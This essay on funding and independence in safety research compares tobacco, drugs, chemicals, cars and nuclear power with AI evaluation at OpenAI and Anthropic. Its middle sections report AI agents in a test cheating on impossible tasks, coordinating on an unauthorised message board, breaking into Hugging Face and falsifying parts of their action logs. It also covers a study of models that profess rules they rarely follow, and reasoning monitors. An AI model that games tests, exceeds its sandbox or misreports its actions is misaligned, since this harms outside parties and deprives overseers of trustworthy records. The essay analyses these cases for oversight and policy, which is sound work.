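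The institute's best-known test came after the EPA set limits on fine particles in 1997. The EPA had relied partly on the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA also used an American Cancer Society study of more than 550,000 adults, which found death rates 17% higher in the most polluted cities than in the least polluted. Industry groups and members of Congress attacked the methods, and some demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality and did not want to publish their records.

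Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise an independent check. Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) sets out how it worked:

1. The board appointed a panel of experts, which chose a team from the University of Ottawa by competition.
2. The team received the confidential data, compared a sample with the original records and repeated the calculations.
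3. It then tried other methods and added factors that the original researchers had left out, to see whether the results changed.
4. A separate panel reviewed the findings. Neither the EPA nor the companies reviewed the report before publication.

The team found a few minor errors in the data. It put the increase in deaths at 28% instead of 26% for the Six Cities study, and 18% instead of 17% for the larger one. Adding information on exercise and marital status hardly changed the results. The link between particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, or included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The review panel added that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused the deaths.

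The result was credible partly because the industry had reason to hope for a different one. A carmaker could not easily dismiss the finding as government propaganda, because its own industry supplied half of the institute's usual budget. The competition for the work and the separate review also made it hard for either side to steer the outcome.

This is the most encouraging of the five cases for AI companies that fund outside research. A similar institute could settle disputes about a model's dangers by giving an independent team confidential access and letting it publish its findings. The Alignment Project already mixes public and company money, but its funders may set their own terms.

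The institute did not replace the law, though. The EPA had set the standard three years before the reanalysis appeared, and the Clean Air Act made it enforceable. Shared research showed that the rule had a sound basis. Without the law, a carmaker could have accepted every finding and still declined to change its engines.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and pay for it through membership dues. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and rate each plant. The institute presents the ratings privately to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about its problems. Every operator has reason to care how the others run their plants, because another serious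 accident could turn the public against all of them.

King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, in a detailed 1994 study, judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Rees also pointed to what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses plants and can shut them down. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. Each time the commission then did its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Private pressure carried more weight because operators knew it could lead to a shutdown.

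Other conditions also helped. There were few operators, so they could watch one another closely. Regulation limited competition between them, so a plant that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose customers to a faster rival. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely, and a month's delay can matter a great deal to them.

The institute's own effect is hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every company usually joins such a programme at the same time, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so plants might have become safer without peer inspections.

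### Comparing the five industries

| Industry | Who paid | Who controlled the research or checks | Law behind it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Cigarette companies | The companies and their lawyers, with outside scientific advisers | No duty to prove safety before sale | Decades of doubt; a settlement dissolved the research bodies |
| Medicine, drug trials | Usually the manufacturer | Usually the manufacturer, with the FDA reviewing the data | Trials and approval required before sale | Sponsored trials more often favoured the product |
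| Medicine, user fees | Drug companies, by law | The FDA | The same duty, plus a compulsory fee | Faster reviews; concern about dependence and deadlines |
| Chemicals | Member companies | The companies themselves, with outside certifiers from 2005 | Compulsory emissions reports and pollution rules | No clear cut in pollution; fewer accidents |
| Cars | EPA and the motor industry, about half each | An independent institute | Enforceable air quality standards | The reanalysis largely confirmed the disputed findings |
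| Nuclear power | Operators | The operators' own institute | A regulator that can close plants | Reportedly safer plants, but no comparison group |

In these five cases, voluntary action worked best where a government could also compel companies to act. But five hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule. They differ in many ways at once, so nobody can tell whether nuclear power's results came more from its regulator, its small number of operators or its weak competition. Only the chemical studies compared members of a programme with non-members, and their estimates of the size of the effect differ.

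The cases may also be unrepresentative. Tobacco is famous because lawsuits forced the companies to release their documents, and quieter failures may have left no such record. Successes may be missing too, because historians of regulation would have little reason to write about an industry that solved a safety problem early through private research and so never needed a law.

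## What outside AI safety research has found and what changed because of it

Outside AI safety research has a much shorter record than research on tobacco or car exhaust, but some of it can now be traced from funding to results. For a grant to help produce a good law, researchers first have to find something out, and someone has to turn the finding into a test or safeguard that works on real products. Companies may then adopt it, and a standards body or legislature may require it of everyone.

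The link between funding and findings is the easiest to trace, because researchers publish their findings and acknowledge their funders. Companies rarely say which paper or critic persuaded them to change a practice, so there is less evidence that findings lead companies to act, and less still that they lead to laws.

### Early results from the Alignment Project

Papers began to appear within eight months after the UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project's first awards. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), which credits the Alignment Project and the US National Science Foundation, is about how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult to check in full. It develops a method mathematically and then implements it. Work this theoretical may take years to reach a product, or may never reach one.

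Another paper from the project, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), tests a technique that developers could use now. In alignment midtraining, a developer trains a model on many documents about how it should behave before training it on examples of particular tasks. Developers can't show a model the right behaviour for every situation, so they hope it will apply the principles from the documents where the examples don't cover a situation. The paper examines how well those principles survive the later training.

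Researchers invented a world in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained each model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples did not show which motive was right. They tested the models on cases where the two motives led to different choices.

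The largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after learning from the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after learning from the profit documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. With this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time.

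In conversation, though, the charter model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. If a law tested models by asking them about their principles, a model that followed its rules 90% of the time and one that followed them 13% of the time could both pass.

The documents also fell short on rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the examples covered only five. Learning from the charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Those rates are still too low for a developer to rely on for an important rule.

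Nobody outside the frontier developers knows whether their models have the same weakness. Baines and colleagues used an invented task and a simplified training process, and they say their methods may not match what the companies do. They ask the companies to be more open so that the question can be settled. The grant paid for the experiment, but it could not give the researchers the information needed to tell whether the result applies to products people use.

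It is too early to judge the Alignment Project as a whole. The first papers are likely to come from projects that could produce results quickly, so they may not be typical of all 60. The same caution applies to the Frontier Model Forum's 11 grants. A fair assessment would need to wait until most projects had reported and include the ones that found nothing.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

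After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the AI agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

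Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the test also checked their method. According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only in small trials that were easy to spot. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

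These findings are useful for designing safety tests. An impossible task can provoke the behaviour that a test is supposed to measure safely, and evaluators can't assume that an agent's transcript is accurate.

### How much access the investigators had

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The extra access led them to revise and expand their findings considerably.

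METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for less than a week's work. That is eight times the largest safety grant that Thinking Machines Lab offers. Without the credits, they would have had to find other funding or work much more slowly.

The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search them. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

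OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI also chose the dates it covered. The table shows who examined some of the main questions. OpenAI's answers come from its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published the same day as the outside report. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the incident.

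| Question | Who examined it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Why did agents attack Hugging Face? | The outside investigators and OpenAI | The investigators emphasised the agents' wish to understand the scoring; OpenAI gave more weight to their search for solutions |
| How did training lead to this behaviour? | OpenAI and its advisers | Cheating and unauthorised communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model |
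| What happened before and after the attack? | Mostly OpenAI and its advisers | Agents began using message boards in May and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| Would existing safeguards have caught it? | OpenAI and its advisers | Monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Will the new safeguards work? | OpenAI and its advisers | OpenAI has introduced some and is still building others |

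The disagreement over the agents' motive affects what a developer should fix. Blocking access to published answers would help if agents mainly wanted to look up solutions, but less if they already had the answers and were worried about how the test would score them. Without the outside report, the public would have had only OpenAI's interpretation of the motive, and it still has only OpenAI's interpretation of training and safeguards.

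OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report. It also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The investigators also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But if investigators with no payment at stake soften their wording to protect future access, evaluators who need the next contract may soften theirs more.

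One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested requiring it by law for sufficiently serious incidents. The investigators were more positive, praising OpenAI's openness and calling the exercise an excellent precedent.

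METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's planned remedies addressed the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR said this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation, the kind that took place, could give the public basic facts sooner.

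The published findings have already led to more outside research. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident with lessons for testing, cites work by all three investigators and Hugging Face's own disclosure. Its funding came from the US Army Research Laboratory and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the Alignment Project's backers.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced its first major changes on 18 August, eight days before the outside report came out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI had also paused some work, tightened the isolation of its test systems and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

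OpenAI added on 26 August that it now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during a test or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

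It isn't clear how much the outside investigation contributed to these changes. The investigators had been visiting since July and had given OpenAI earlier versions of their report, so they could have influenced decisions before publication. OpenAI says in its technical report that the investigators' assessment informed its own analysis, but it attributes the changes to the break-in and to the capabilities of Astra, a model it was about to release.

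OpenAI now rewards models for recognising impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell how much credit outside research deserves for this. The outside investigators found that such tasks drove agents to cheat. OpenAI's own staff had also found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so OpenAI might have made the same change without the investigators.

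Before the break-in, OpenAI already had the most important safeguard, which was monitoring its models' reasoning. It used this monitoring in many training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI says that the system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

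More research grants would not have fixed that, but a law requiring monitoring during internal tests might have, if legislators had realised beforehand that those tests could endanger other companies.

### How a field can be biased when every result is true

Tobacco companies biased the debate about smoking largely by choosing which questions to fund. Technology companies can also control the data that researchers need. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways technology companies can influence a field. Most of its examples concern social media, especially Meta, so they show how companies could bias AI research but not how much they have.

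One way companies can influence outside research is to fund studies of users' behaviour rather than of the product. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on how to discourage people from sharing false information. Such research may be useful, but it makes the problem look like the user's fault. An AI developer could likewise fund many studies of how people should check a chatbot's answers and very few of why the chatbot makes things up.

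Research topics can be lopsided even when no company intends it. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The respondents wanted to do more research with human participants than they did. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the largest obstacle, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding, at 2.3. One interviewee estimated that a computing paper costs less than $1,000, while another abandoned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant.

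Bo and colleagues argue that grant programmes add to the imbalance by describing their topics in technical terms, and they give the Alignment Project as an example. Someone who wants to study how people come to depend on a chatbot may not apply. But OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers and children show that companies can also fund studies of people. The survey has its own bias, since the team recruited largely through one conference, included few researchers from industry, and itself does research with human participants.

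A company that controls data can influence studies it doesn't pay for. Researchers in Social Science One, a programme for sharing Facebook data, waited almost two years for the data. They had published several papers before it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate. But the Social Science One researchers had no other source to check the data against, so Meta's error carried over into the published research.

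A company can also change its product during a study. While academics were working with Meta to study how its platforms affected the 2020 US election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. The researchers did not disclose these measures when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the measures to filters fitted to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

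Even the choice of statistical standard can favour a product. Researchers usually call a result significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there was no real effect. In the election research, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, and this probability was 1.5%. Because the researchers had tested many outcomes, they reasonably applied a correction, which raised the probability to 7.6%, and they treated the result as not significant. However, Meta's own research on the platform's benefits for well-being had used a limit of 10%, under which the effect on voting would have counted as significant.

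Academics don't always disclose their funding in published studies. Meta's research website lists more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged its funding. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers. But the researchers also found individual academics who had not disclosed their links to industry.

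Over time, a company can change who leads a field by giving its data and money only to researchers who honestly prefer methods that tend to find little harm. Those researchers can then publish more, get better jobs and become the editors and reviewers who judge everybody else's work. For example, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that drug companies funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and that many of those scientists became leaders in the field.

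Career pressure also exists without company money. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that the student's supervisor mainly wanted to improve scores on standard AI tests, so they fitted in other questions while making the work look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee worried that people defer to AI companies because they assume the companies have the best scientists. An interviewee from the technical side noticed that some people in AI safety think little good work comes from traditional universities.

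People who test AI for a living also have a financial interest. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026) work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments. They disclose that the paper's recommendations, which include audit procedures and wider security standards, could expand the market for Irregular's services. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but a legislature that consults only developers and evaluators will hear only from people with money at stake.

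### The companies hold the models and the data

Despite these worries, researchers need material that only companies have. No outsider could have counted the agents in the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's records, and a researcher who refused all help from companies would have far less to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this and don't want to separate universities from industry completely, because working with companies gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps research reach real products. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees argued that companies doing risky research should work more like academics, with their methods open to outside criticism.

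This is a good reason for researchers to accept access when a company offers it, but a weaker reason to let the company decide who gets access, which questions researchers can ask and what they may publish. Governments can make those decisions instead. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lays the groundwork for researchers to obtain data from online platforms. They warn that delays and poor data could persist under the law, because companies still have little incentive to share data quickly and correctly.

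### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think a rule that threatens an industry's profits should rest on clear evidence of harm. But an industry that controls the evidence can delay the rule by keeping the evidence to itself.

Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that AI policy should follow scientific understanding instead of hype, and that governments should help produce the evidence they need. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers.

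In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think AI regulation should first aim to find and study the risks. They list 15 measures that would help, such as registering models, requiring independent assessments and reporting incidents, and find that governments from Brazil to South Korea could do more.

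Both papers support laws that produce evidence, so they agree more than their titles suggest. It is harder to decide how much proof a government needs before it restricts a product. Waiting is dangerous if the harm could be severe or irreversible, but acting early risks writing a bad test into law, which might reassure the public about an unsafe model or block a safe one.

The answer depends on the kind of rule. A rule that blocks a release needs a test that predicts how a model will act, and Baines and colleagues showed that asking a model about its principles can fail badly at this. More research would improve such a rule. A duty to report serious incidents and admit investigators needs much less science. Wijk and colleagues produced a useful account in six days, despite gaps in their data and an unreliable AI assistant.

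Such a duty would not have guaranteed an early warning. An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was, so OpenAI might not have recognised it as something to report.

Compulsory investigations could also make staff less forthcoming. OpenAI's researchers answered questions readily and collected extra data during a busy period, whereas a company facing a penalty might have its lawyers review every answer. But a regulator could have set the dates and included the safeguards and planned remedies in the investigation. It could also have investigated a company that would never have invited METR in.

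## Promises of outside assessment at AI companies, compared with what was delivered

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could do so only because OpenAI gave them access. Voluntary support can replace a law only if the public can rely on companies to keep their promises.

### Scores for the 2023 commitments

In 2023, AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including to have independent experts do some of the testing of their systems before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies against a list of specific actions that would show they were keeping each promise. Companies received credit only for what they had disclosed publicly.

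The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run a copy of it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company with excellent security may say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and would get no points for it under the rubric. But customers and legislators have the same public information as the researchers, and they can't rely on protection that nobody outside the company can confirm. The study therefore recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

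All the companies had made public promises to the same government, but some could show they had done far more than others. A legislature that judged the scheme by OpenAI, the best performer, rather than by the average company would overestimate how much protection the scheme gave.

### Pledges to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding promise to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind their dangers. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

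OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in April 2025. A new version of its Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce the adjustment, and would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The companies' reasoning may be correct, but it undermines the idea that pledges can replace a law. If one company promises to pause only if a competitor does too, and the competitor never pauses, the promise has no effect, however sincere it is. A law that made both companies pause would remove the first company's stated reason for continuing.

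A company can also do more than it has promised. OpenAI paused some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in, when public attention was intense and its own systems had just failed. But nobody could have counted on that pause beforehand, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it.

### How much one promise can tell us

Scores like these cover many companies but show little about how a promise changes as it becomes a contract. A single case can show that. One broken promise is also enough to disprove the claim that companies reliably keep their word, though keeping one doesn't establish it, because unreliable companies also keep many of their promises, especially the easy ones.

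Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a reliable company keeps 98% of its promises and an unreliable one keeps 70%, and that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either. If the company keeps one promise, the chance that it is reliable rises from 50% to about 58%. If it breaks one, the chance falls to about 6%. The observer should learn more from a promise that has become hard to keep, because the two kinds of company differ most in how often they keep such promises.

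A promise of outside access is worth following because keeping it becomes a burden for the company. Assessors may see trade secrets, take up staff time and publish embarrassing findings.

### The pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors. One principle was that developers should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is harder to justify for a finding that a company has broken its own rules than for a security fault.

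Apollo Research argued on 29 September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that experiments on unreleased models would ideally use the code and infrastructure available to an employee studying similar questions, including training code.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

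- Apollo Research is checking whether models might secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
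- Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether a trained model behaves as intended.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models to help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour.

These are serious subjects, and the first three could produce findings unwelcome to OpenAI. Zvi welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He also points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

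### The terms

The table compares the November terms with what an OpenAI employee would normally have. Altman promised employee-level access, so this is the right comparison for access. It is a poor one for independence, because an employee depends on the company for a salary and can't publish a critical report on it.

| | An employee | The assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access to staff | Can talk to colleagues freely | Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with approved staff, but can ask for others; Transluce gets researchers chosen to provide context |
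| Internal messages | Uses the company's Slack | No access to Slack |
| Duration | Continuing | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Publication | No general right to publish | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Does not arise | OpenAI may remove confidential information; Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |
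| Payment | A salary from OpenAI | METR takes no fee; OpenAI's general policy offers assessors payment or credits |

If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. For example, an engineer who isn't on the list and notices that a monitor was switched off during a training run would have to raise it with Apollo knowing that OpenAI would learn of the contact. Apollo's formal conversations also go on record, and its team works on OpenAI's equipment.

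OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. There are good reasons for each exception, but a company could use the last one to withhold a great deal of embarrassing material. OpenAI also promises not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but that does not help with evidence that Apollo never sees.

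Apollo's main protection is its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's reports will list questions it couldn't assess. If Apollo reports no sign of subversion during internal use, readers can check whether it saw all the records or only a sample that OpenAI selected. Without that information, they couldn't tell whether there was no subversion to find or Apollo lacked the access to find it.

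### Better publication rights, limited access

OpenAI's assessors had weaker publication rights earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR attributed this to the sensitive information it had received, but communications staff can object to a sentence for reasons unrelated to security.

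METR and Redwood Research then tried a form of embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the evaluators could not then disclose independently. They said they expected more transparency in future.

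Apollo got some of that transparency in November. It can tell readers when a redaction weakens its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer. The comparison is rough because the projects and evaluators were different, but OpenAI seems to have agreed to stronger publication rights for evaluators within a few months.

The summer pilot and the November agreements both gave outsiders access to selected systems for a limited time. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Transluce said at the outset that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

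### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. In her view, interviews help outsiders because staff can tell them what they are missing. She also objected to the lack of access to Slack, where an assessor could see what employees tell one another about a problem before anyone writes an official account.

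Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and has set different terms for each organisation. Different terms make some sense for different tasks, but they make it hard to say what "embedded assessment" guarantees. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. The company told NPR it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

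This is a fair defence of starting small. A company that gave 20 outsiders full access on the first day could leak its own secrets or its customers' data, and CNA mentions Reuters' reporting that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. It is a weaker defence of the September pledge, because Altman didn't promise a pilot that might lead to employee-like access, and standards were lacking in September just as they were in November.

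OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the promise. By early December, however, the dispute had shifted to the scope of even the narrower agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the evaluation. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that outside experts told TechCrunch this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems pursue the goals their makers intended.

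Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. According to Chen, the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed that someone had tried to influence decisions publicly during talks. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the limits on access are.

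The disagreement matters because of the claims Apollo has to assess. Records of one training run could help show whether that run rewarded subversion, but showing whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them would require records of that use. Nightingale predicts in a memorandum that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If so, the meta-transparency right will at least let Apollo explain why, though that would be much less useful than finding out whether the model is safe.

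Chen's complaint also shows the risk of speaking up. Apollo has more to lose than the Hugging Face investigators did, because it needs OpenAI's cooperation for months and OpenAI controls any extension.

### The dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the investigators. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that the three employees had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration.

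The researchers describe events at the company differently. Mikita Balesni recalls that in the week of the dismissal, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. After the November announcement, Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon. All three think the new arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

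The former OpenAI employees know more about the company's dealings with evaluators than almost any outsider, but they have just lost their jobs there, and the company has legitimate reasons to punish leaks. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI treated them fairly without knowing exactly what they shared. Balesni's account of the negotiations is easier to assess, because the terms published a few weeks later did offer less access than an employee has.

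Even if the dismissals were justified, they could affect the assessments. Assessors rely on staff to mention tests that went wrong or files that nobody thought to share. Employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs over information given to outsiders may answer only what they are asked. An agreement with clear rules about what staff may say would reduce their fear of dismissal, and a law protecting employees who speak to assessors would reduce it further.

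### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic was the first to make the pledge. METR's *Updates*, a list of the evaluator's publications, shows regular work on the company. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. In October and November it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misbehaviour in high-stakes settings and on the risks of automating AI research.

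Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are valuable, but Anthropic was already allowing them before the pledge. METR had reviewed one as early as October 2025. Such a review also differs from an embedded evaluation, because the company writes the report and the reviewer responds to it. METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, six months before the pledge. None of the publications METR listed between the pledge and early November describes its staff working inside Anthropic.

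Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits, and it also has a paid arrangement with Accenture. The Accenture arrangement could count as "embedded" assessment without being very independent. OpenAI has probably attracted more criticism partly because it and its assessors published so many of their terms, which critics could then compare with its promises.

### Who pays the assessors

METR accepts no payment for its assessments of AI risk, including those at OpenAI, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but it accepts access to models and free use of them. It can afford to refuse fees because it has other backers. In August it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly ten times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

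Evaluators who refuse payment still need companies to invite them back, because donated money can't buy access to an unreleased model if the company doesn't want to show it. Refusing payment also doesn't guarantee freedom to publish. METR took no fee for its June evaluation, but OpenAI's lawyers still had to approve the text.

Other evaluators may not be able to copy METR. A small organisation without large donors would have to choose between accepting a developer's money and not doing the work. A rule against the payments and credits that OpenAI offers could leave only a few well-funded groups doing evaluations.

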